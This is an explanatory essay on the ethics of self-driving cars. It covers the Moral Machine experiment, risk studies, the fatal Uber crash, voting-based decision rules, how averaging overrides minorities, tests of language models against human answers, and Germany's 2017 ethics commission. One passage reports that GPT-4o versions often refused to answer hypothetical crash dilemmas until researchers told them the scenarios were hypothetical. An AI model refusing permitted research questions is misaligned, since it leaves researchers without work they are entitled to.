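In a real emergency nobody knows beforehand who will die, because that depends on the speed and weight of the vehicles, the road surface, the weather and the health of the people hit. The philosophers Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that judging risks is categorically different from judging outcomes known for certain. If so, the answers given on the website might not apply to real traffic at all.

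Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes experiments that he and Matthias Uhl designed to test this. They showed 1,011 Americans one dilemma each. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% still would. If certainty and risk were categorically different to people, the answers should have differed between the two cases, but they barely did.

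The researchers then raised the five people's chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%. Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually, to 49% at the last step. When each of the five has an 80% chance of escape, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if the trolley is diverted. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would have no reason to prefer either option, which roughly fits the nearly even split among respondents.

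Another experiment replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car approaching a narrow stretch of road, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The single worker's risk was always 1%, while the risk to the five was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the risks were equal, 90% of respondents wanted the car to endanger the single worker, and that share fell as the risk to the five fell. The answers were nearly the same as in the trolley version, even though an accident was now very unlikely.

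For the number of victims, then, the website's certain deaths look like one end of a continuous scale of probability. Varying the probability also shows how much less likely the larger group's deaths must be before people change sides, which the website could not measure. But these experiments varied only numbers and probabilities, so they don't show whether the preference for the young would weaken in the same way.

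The preference for staying on course seems to depend on the scenario. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake hard in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or brake while swerving and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The pedestrian's risk of being hit was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the bystander's was 50% or unknown.

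Respondents took the stated probabilities into account but treated staying in the lane as the default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release about the study, nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's 50%. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% still preferred to stay in the lane.

The second experiment asked people to judge, after the event, what the car should have done. If it had stayed in its lane, their answers were the same whether or not it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20% when it had hit someone. A manufacturer whose car swerves and kills a bystander can therefore expect harsher criticism than one whose car brakes in its lane and kills a pedestrian.

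On the Moral Machine, visitors let the car stay on course only 53% of the time. One likely reason this differs from Meder and colleagues' result is that the website's car had no brakes, so staying on course did nothing to protect anyone. Another is that Meder and colleagues' scenes had one person on each side, with no difference such as age to settle the choice. The website's small preference for staying on course therefore doesn't mean that the public is indifferent to swerving.

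There is a physical argument for the same default. A tyre has limited grip, which it must divide between slowing the car and turning it, so a car that swerves cannot brake as hard. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that braking in a straight line is always the least risky course, because the car can know so little about the outcome. The Moral Machine removes that option by having the brakes fail, and many of its dilemmas would disappear if the brakes worked.

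### Recognising the people in the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, seven months before the *Nature* article appeared, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

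| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
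| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Even classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their movement to predict that they would cross, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

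When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the car could not prevent the collision within the system's braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

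By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly when it first took her for a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres away. It needed about 28 metres to stop at the hardest braking the system allowed, or a little over 40 if it built up the braking as gradually as the system's limits required. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

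The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. None of these failures involved choosing between victims.

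A car that cannot reliably tell a woman with a bicycle from another vehicle cannot act on whether she is a doctor or homeless. This is the most damaging complaint about realism for the website's findings on social status and fitness, because those preferences could not become instructions for a car even if everyone endorsed them. Counting people and telling a small child from an adult are closer to what sensors can do, but any rule based on such features would also need to cover cases where the classification is doubtful.

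Uber's car was a prototype, and driverless cars have improved a great deal since. But *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a review published in June 2026, still finds that deployed systems fail mainly through perception and classification errors. It adds that data published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, suggest much lower rates of injury and property damage than human drivers have.

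In another serious robotaxi accident, in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her as it drove to the side of the road. The Moral Machine's scenes end at the moment of impact, so the experiment could not test people's views on what a car should do next. Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe surveyed 1,138 Americans about this and found a strong preference for cars that stop after a crash, call the police and record what happened. Most respondents wrongly assumed that self-driving cars could already do so, and many were willing to pay for the technology. Whether a car would behave properly afterwards also affected which of two fatal collisions respondents thought it should choose.

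### How much rarity matters

Crash rates do not show how often a car had to choose between two groups of people. Krügel reports that many engineers think such choices are so rare that they should not influence design at all, and that some regard work on them as a waste of resources. These engineers would rather avoid such situations, and Germany's ethics commission also wanted cars designed so that dilemmas do not arise. The 2020 article *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses arguments based on these dilemmas as too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

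The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that real dilemmas should be rare, because they require a car that cannot avoid a crash but can still control where it goes. A car with that much control can usually avoid the crash.

Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how frequent these cases are. Drivers who die in a crash cannot report that they faced a dilemma, and those who survive may not have noticed it. They add that, however rare these cases are, "we need to agree beforehand on how they should be solved."

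A car will do something in every case, so its makers are choosing what it does even if they never discuss it. Events that are rare for one driver are also less rare for a company. Something that happens once in 100 million miles would happen about three times, on average, to a fleet that drives 300 million. But the rule for these cases could be as simple as "brake in your lane", and the rarer the dilemmas, the fewer lives a more elaborate rule could save. Rarity is therefore a good argument against spending much engineering effort on ranking victims, but not against deciding what the car should do.

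Unrealistic cases can still be informative. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, the best defence of such cases is that philosophers learn from the contrast between two similar cases, not from the answer to either one. If people respond differently when only one detail changes, that detail matters to them, even if both cases are far-fetched. Paulo and colleagues think this argument could defend the Moral Machine in principle, perhaps with small changes to its design.

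The defence fits the AMCE, which is a contrast of this kind. The AMCE can show that people care about a feature, but not how much weight the feature should have once deaths are uncertain. Krügel's results suggest that the weight given to the number of people shrinks steadily as the danger to the larger group falls.

### Judging ordinary driving

Julian De Freitas, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2021, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that developers should test cars for common sense in ordinary traffic. According to the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they want cars' behavior to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Uniform means that a car treats similar situations alike, and explainable means that people can understand why it acted as it did. The researchers expect that there will more often be a ranking of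 aims, such as safety first, then the rules of the road, then the flow of traffic, than a single right answer.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line. A car that never crosses the line would have to wait until the van left, while one that crosses without enough room would endanger oncoming drivers. Most people could say what a sensible driver would do, and their answers would apply to everyday driving. But asking for reasonable behaviour doesn't settle how much extra risk oncoming drivers should bear so that the car's passengers can get past.

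### Sharing out the risk

Almost every manoeuvre moves some risk from one person to another. A car that keeps away from a cyclist drives closer to oncoming traffic. Uber's one-second delay spared passengers and following drivers some needless emergency stops but increased the risk to anyone who really was in front of the car. Patents from Google and Waymo describe cars that compare manoeuvres by their expected risk.

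Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that makes this distribution explicit. At each step it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user:

risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

The software estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age, gender and other personal features. It avoids any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path is available, and picks the remaining path with the lowest cost.

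The cost combines several principles with comfort and progress towards the destination. One principle lowers the average risk to everybody, another reduces the differences between people's risks, and a third limits the worst possible injury. The software also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules, but never ignores their risk.

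A simplified example shows how probability and harm trade off. A self-driving car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist while another car, with only a driver, approaches. The assumed harm from hitting the cyclist is 0.8 to the cyclist and 0 to the passenger. The assumed harm from hitting the other car is 0.2 each to its driver and the passenger. The collision probabilities are invented and much higher than in real traffic. The risks are in thousandths.

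| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting cyclist | Chance of hitting oncoming car | Cyclist's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.40% | 0.10% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Move over slightly | 0.20% | 0.40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Move over a lot | 0.15% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Passing close to the cyclist causes the fewest collisions and is safest for the passenger, so both an engineer who only counted collisions and a selfish passenger would choose it. Moving over slightly gives the lowest total risk, because a collision with the cyclist does more harm than one with the car. Moving over a lot gives everyone the same risk.

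The software moves over a lot if equality counts as much as average risk, but only slightly if equality counts less than a quarter as much. A maximum acceptable risk of 3 in 1,000 per person would rule out passing close, whatever the weights. No one in this example faces certain death, but the cyclist's risk still depends on the weights chosen.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights for the principles, and compared it with software that minimised only the car's own risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical software, while the highest risks to the car were similar. But the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated accidents was about the same with both programs, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They leave the weights to "a social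 consensus agreed upon by all road users".

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a study of motion planning, supports their reason for looking beyond the car itself. Its planner can minimise risk from any road user's viewpoint, and the study found that the risk to others generally differs from the risk to the car. Software that protects only its own vehicle can therefore increase the risk to other road users.

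Researchers can also ask about such weights in surveys. Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of 1,807 German adults a self-driving car between two other road users and let them slide it left or right. The middle position minimised the chance of a collision, but on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They moved it just as far when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, although this raised their own risk. But respondents in the 2015 surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did not want to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers. Accepting a tiny imaginary risk is easier than accepting certain death, so Krügel and Uhl's result may not predict what people would buy.

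Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the comparison to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. A large majority in every country weighed the severity of an accident against its probability, and the countries hardly differed. They conclude that the world could agree more easily on how to share risk than on what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. That is plausible, but their measure covers the number and type of road users, not their age or status. In the Moral Machine, too, countries differed less over numbers than over status.

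Even if people agreed on individual manoeuvres, the result for a whole fleet might still be unfair. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that to make self-driving cars acceptably safe, manufacturers must not only lower total risk but also avoid transferring risk to vulnerable people. A fleet could halve all road deaths while killing more pedestrians than human drivers do, and it would still look like an improvement if only the totals were compared.

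Personal features can still matter in this approach. Older people are more easily injured than younger ones, so a car that included age in its estimate of harm would keep further away from them. The Moral Machine's visitors, by contrast, mostly sacrificed the older group when they had to choose. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age out to comply with what ethics committees and the law in many countries require, although this makes their estimates of harm less accurate.

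## Turning the answers into a decision rule or a test for AI models

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planning software to a social consensus. A year before the *Nature* article appeared, computer scientists had tried to compute such a consensus from the Moral Machine's answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan of the Moral Machine team, built a program that chooses between crash outcomes by simulating a vote among 1.3 million visitors to the website. They argued that because ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, society's pooled opinion is the best available substitute. The program was meant only for cases in which the car cannot avoid a crash and the law does not settle what to do.

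### A vote among 1.3 million simulated voters

The program starts from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which give the count of each of the twenty character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

The program then learns 23 weights for each person, one for each number. An outcome's score for that person is the weighted sum:

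score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

People do not always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model treats each choice as partly random:

P(person chooses A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The program picks the weights that make the person's clicks most probable.

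The program averages the weights from all 1.3 million models into a single set in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to run every model. When a crash is unavoidable, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

A theorem in the paper justifies this last step. Voting rules often disagree when there are three or more options. For example, the option with the most first places may lose under a Borda count, which also gives points for lower places. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in the averaged model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under any rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make an option do worse because it moved up in somebody's ranking. Almost all familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so nobody has to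 choose among them for the car. The theorem holds because any ranking that puts the top-scoring option above a rival is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

But the theorem applies to the averaged model, not the 1.3 million separate ones. To check how much averaging distorts the results, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 test cases with those of a Borda count among the separate models, estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

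These percentages show that the average summarizes the simulated voters well, but they don't measure how closely those voters resemble the real ones. Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, because many sets of weights would fit the answers equally well. In a test on invented voters with known weights, using 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the right winner only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of answers may be too small and that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging would cancel random noise but not a bias that most visitors share.

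They also describe a project that avoids some of these problems, in which a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, used the same approach to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the subject well. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

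### Learning a person's weights from eight answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to learn more about a person from a few answers. Their model also gives each person a set of weights, but on general features such as "female", "elderly" or "non-human" instead of on each of the twenty characters. It can therefore use a person's answer about a female doctor to help predict how they would judge a female athlete.

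The model also assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average weights of their group, such as a country. Kim and colleagues call this average the group norm. The distribution also records which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour babies also tend to favour pregnant women, a person's answer about a baby improves the estimate of their weight for pregnant women. In an illustration with 99 Danish visitors, the model estimated the Danish norm and each visitor's own weights from 1,287 answers.

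To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 choices of 10,000 visitors and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. It did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights and a version that treated each person separately, and its accuracy improved as the sample grew.

They also had evidence that the weights reflect something about how people decide. Among 1,727 American visitors, decisions took longest in scenes where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. This fits the kidney studies, in which people wavered most over close decisions.

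Kim and colleagues call their scores utilities and trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that utility in utilitarianism is valuable in itself, while these utilities only measure individual preferences. A high weight for executives means that visitors tended to spare executives, not that executives' lives are worth more. The objection also applies to the averaged weights in the voting system, which still only measure preferences.

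### How averaging can override a minority every time

In an invented example, 100 voters fall into three groups. They judge dilemmas between younger and older pedestrians, and they care only about age and who is crossing legally. In the lower three rows of the table, a positive number means the younger pedestrians have the higher score, and a negative number means the older ones do.

| | Youth-first (45 voters) | Law-first (30 voters) | Elders-first (25 voters) | Average |
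|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for being younger | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Weight for crossing legally | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| No signals | +4 | +1 | −2 | +1.6 |
| Younger group on green, older on red | +5 | +3 | −1 | +2.9 |
| Younger group on red, older on green | +3 | −1 | −3 | +0.3 |

A car with the average weights spares the younger group in all three dilemmas. The elders-first voters, a quarter of the population, want the older group spared every time. The car would go against their preference every time these dilemmas recurred while the rule was in force.

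The average also overrides a majority when the younger group crosses on red. Fifty-five of the 100 voters lean towards sparing the older group, but those who favour the young win because they have larger weights. The voting system gives more weight to people who answer consistently, so someone who always spares the young shifts the average more than someone who usually spares whoever is crossing legally.

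The accuracy test would count this dilemma as an error because the simulated voters would have chosen differently. It would count the other two as successes because the elders-first voters would lose those votes too. A system can therefore score 98% on this test even if a minority never wins.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the problem mathematically. They assumed a population of two groups, a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how far two groups disagree. It is 0° if their weights match and 180° if they are exact opposites. Feffer and colleagues gave all the arrows the same length, so nobody gained influence by being more consistent. If the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority's share of the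 disputes is

share the minority wins = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

The following figures apply this formula to a minority of 25%.

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 23% |
| 90° | 50% | 20% |
| 120° | 67% | 16% |
| 150° | 83% | 9% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A group that makes up a quarter of the population always wins less than a quarter of its disputes with the majority, and the more it disagrees with the majority, the less it wins.

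All this assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues also analysed the case where each group reports whatever weights would serve it best. The minority can exaggerate to pull the average towards its own view, but the majority can always exaggerate in the other direction and restore the average to exactly what it wants. If the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 25%, an equilibrium exists unless the two groups' preferences are more than about 160° apart.

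Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since their answers did not control any car. They might have had a reason if the site had been setting the rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the voting system, says that people should not be able to gain by lying about their preferences or by voting several times. An open website that anyone can replay would be hard to protect against repeat voting.

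Feffer and colleagues do not think that a better formula would solve the problem. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to lie, but in their model the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Another method is to follow the preferences of one person drawn at random. A 25% minority then gets its way 25% of the time and no one has a reason to lie, but economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people with conflicting values may also need an opportunity to discuss them.

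Their model divides the population into two uniform groups, which is much simpler than any real population. It is also not always unfair for a minority to lose, since someone loses in any vote. But voters in a democracy usually face many different questions and can hope to win some of them. A rule for cars would cover the same few questions every time, so the same people would keep losing.

### Countries as voters

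A different approach is to ask which rules enough people find acceptable, rather than which rule is best on average. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* A society may consent to many options, one or none. They give three reasons for refusing an option: too few people support it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

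To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues start from a veto rule proposed by the economist Hervé Moulin. Under Moulin's rule, a quarter of the voters can block the quarter of the options they like least, provided they agree and none of them finds those options acceptable. But this rule can let through options that hardly anybody supports, so Dong and colleagues propose a version that makes unpopular options easier to block. In their version, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can always block a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. A quarter of the voters can block a third of them, and half the voters can block anything they find unacceptable.

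Dong and colleagues tried these rules on five datasets, including the Moral Machine. For the Moral Machine, each country was one voter, with 24 weights estimated from the choices of the site's visitors from that country. After they removed countries with too little data or a poorly fitting model, 137 remained. The options were policies for self-driving cars, each a set of 24 random weights. They held 60 elections with 100 policies each. In half of them, a country approved the policies it ranked in its top 20%, 30% or 40%. In the rest, it approved any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas where it had a strong view.

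| Rule for giving consent | Elections in which it accepted a policy without majority approval | Elections in which it accepted a policy a minority should have been able to block |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the countries approve | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Proportional veto | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Veto weighted by approval | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A simple majority threshold never violated minority protection in the Moral Machine elections, but it violated it in 37 of 60 elections in a similar test on kidney allocation. Every Moral Machine election also contained at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. Adding a rule that removes clearly worse options left only policies with unanimous approval in the typical election.

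This is weaker evidence for a global rule than it may seem, although it fits the finding that countries mostly agree on the direction of the strongest preferences. The voters in the Moral Machine elections were national averages, while those in the kidney elections were 301 individual people. If a quarter of the people in every country wanted to spare the old, all 137 voters could still favour the young, and the data would not show the minority. The random policies also make agreement easier, since many would have been absurd. An election among plausible policies, with individual people as voters, would be a harder test.

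### Scoring language models against the human average

Since language models such as ChatGPT became widely available, researchers have also used the Moral Machine to test them. They describe a crash in words, ask the model which group the car should spare, and analyse its answers as they would a website visitor's. These tests don't require building a rule into a car, but they again use the average human answer as the standard.

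The largest such study is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied the nine features of the original experiment, and put them to 75 models or versions of models. Those that reason at length before answering got only 5,000, because they were slower. He then calculated nine AMCEs for each model, which measure how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, and compared them with the human figures:

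distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* is the model's AMCE for a feature and *h* is the human AMCE. A distance of 0 would mean the model's AMCEs for all nine features exactly matched the average effects among the website's visitors.

Larger models came closer to the human average. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Takemoto used outside estimates for companies that keep the figure secret. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models, and small models varied much more than large ones. Models that reason before answering were closer still, but mainly if they were small. According to Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning brought a model with a billion parameters about 30% closer, one with 100 billion about 9% closer,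 and one with a trillion no closer at all. Release date made no difference once he accounted for size, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

A model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero. Its distance from people would be about 1, if we take the middle of each AMCE's range across countries as a rough human figure. By Takemoto's simplest equation, the distance is about 1.4 for a typical model with a billion parameters, 0.9 for one with 100 billion and 0.7 for one with a trillion. Many small models were therefore further from the human average than a coin-tossing model would be, and even the largest were usually far from it.

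*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asks models to predict what percentage of people chose each answer, rather than what the car should do. The Moral Machine is one of its 20 datasets, along with opinion surveys and economic games. A score of 100 means a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than assuming that people split evenly between the answers. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across all the datasets. Training models to follow instructions improved their forecasts where people mostly agreed but made them worse where people were divided. This is a drawback for moral dilemmas, where researchers often want to study the disagreement.

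A model's choices can also change after training on something unrelated to cars. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of a simple money game in which two players can cooperate or cheat. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everybody acted as it did, an idea based on Kant's ethics.

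Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on what they call the Moral Machine experiment, although the questions came from two of the 2015 surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them that the scenarios were hypothetical. Both trained versions favoured the car that saved more lives. The self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car when a family member would be riding in it, as people had in the original survey. The Kantian version was just as willing whoever was in the car, and the untrained GPT-4o consistently put other people first. The self-interested version would do best on this question if the test were closeness to human answers, because it reproduced the conflict between approving of a car and wanting to own it, but few people would call it the most ethical of the three.

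### What closeness to the average shows

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using dilemmas to check whether a machine makes ethical decisions. He describes the practical worry behind such tests: crashes are too rare in the training data for a machine to learn how to respond to them. But he argues that the tests misuse philosophers' thought experiments, which Foot and Thomson did not intend to supply correct answers for grading a machine. He accepts that dilemmas can have other uses in research on machine ethics.

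Takemoto would reply that his test has no correct answers. He chose the Moral Machine because it records how strongly people prefer one thing to another without labelling any choice as right, and he says that the human average is not a universal moral standard. This answers part of LaCroix's objection. But Takemoto in effect uses the average as an answer key when he describes a smaller distance from it as better moral judgement and suggests that designers could use his results to weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability".

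*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of another system trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, explains the problem with deriving a decision rule from people's answers. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average guess of a crowd at a fair came very close to the weight of an ox. The method worked because the ox had a true weight that anyone could check. Moral questions have no such check, and the average of people's moral judgements often just reflects the majority's view. The critique gives the example of parts of Europe where most people are prejudiced against Roma people. A model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice.

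The distance has problems even as a measure of human preferences. The AMCE of 0.49 for age is an average over people who disagreed with each other and often with themselves. A model that always spared the younger group would have an AMCE of 1, which is 0.51 from the human figure, and a model that ignored age would have an AMCE of 0, which is 0.49 from it. The test therefore scores two very different policies as almost equally human. To match people exactly, a model would have to let the younger group die in about a quarter of the dilemmas, and nobody has proposed that as a rule for cars.

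The distance can still serve as a warning sign. If a model spares pets over people, or its AMCEs change sharply after an update, its developers should find out why. But a large distance is not always a fault. Suppose a model ignored age, gender, fitness and social status, as Germany's ethics commission wanted cars to do, and matched people exactly on the other five features. By the same rough human figures, its distance would be about 0.6, only slightly below the 0.7 of a typical trillion-parameter model. Most of that distance would come from age and status, and most people preferred equal treatment on status when they could choose it.

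## Why Germany's ethics commission ruled out choosing victims by personal features

Germany's ethics commission wanted self-driving cars to ignore age and social status, but a system that does so scores lower on a test that rewards closeness to the Moral Machine's averages. The commission was not rejecting the public's answers, because it reported sixteen months before the *Nature* article. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, and the transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, presented the final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German engineering academy.

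The commission knew of the surveys that led to the website. Its bibliography of 29 titles includes the *Science* paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, though no footnote refers to it, and the Moral Machine is not on the list. On legal and philosophical grounds, the commission rejected the kind of rule that the website's results would later seem to support.

### The members and how they worked

The Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI) appointed the 14 members and published their report in German and English. BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists the members and their posts. Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn, was a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether German laws comply with the constitution. Three other members also had legal backgrounds: the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, the IT lawyer Dirk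 Heckmann and the former federal prosecutor Kay Nehm. The philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge and Anton Losinger, an auxiliary bishop of Augsburg, brought expertise in ethics and theology. Manfred Broy, Armin Grunwald and Henning Kagermann headed institutions concerned with digital technology, technology assessment and engineering.

The remaining four represented industry and consumers. Renata Jungo Brüngger sat on Daimler's board, and Ulrich Eichhorn led research and development at Volkswagen. August Markl was president of the motoring club ADAC, and Klaus Müller led the federation of consumer organisations. No member of the commission represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists.

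The commission divided its work among five groups. Hilgendorf chaired the one on unavoidable harm, and the others dealt with data, the interaction of people and machines, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. All 14 members met five times in Berlin and took test drives in experimental cars. In January 2017 they heard nine outside experts, including officials for data protection and IT security, an engineer, a car industry representative and the chairman of the German Ethics Council. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemma situations. The commission cited a 2014 article he wrote with Alexander Hevelke on whether a car may offset human lives against each other in an unavoidable crash.

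### What a car should do before it has to choose

Several of the commission's 20 rules concern crashes and build on one another. Under rule 2, protecting people comes before all considerations of usefulness, and the state may license self-driving systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

Rule 5 asks designers to keep dilemma situations from arising. The commission suggested measures such as restricting cars to roads they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, warning people in danger, and building "intelligent" road infrastructure. Cars should also drive defensively. A car that slows down beside a row of parked vans may never have to choose between a child who runs out from behind them and a cyclist in the next lane. The commission accepted that prevention would sometimes fail, at least with the technology of the time.

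Under Rule 7, if a car can prevent injury to a person by damaging property or hitting an animal, its software must accept that damage, as far as this is technically feasible. The commission recognized that some property damage, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could hurt more people than the crash itself. It adopted the rule anyway, reasoning that a simple solution that engineers can build and that prevents the most harm in most cases is better than a perfect one that nobody can build yet. When no person would be hurt, a car should spare highly developed animals before property, because the animals can suffer.

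The commission saw no comparable solution for choices between one human life and another. Under Rule 8, such decisions depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission supported this with the distinction in German criminal law between whether an act is unlawful and whether the person is to blame for it. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court that later considers what she faced in that moment may find that she was not culpable. A programmer who writes the same choice into software months earlier is in a different position, because he has time to think and decides for every future case at once.

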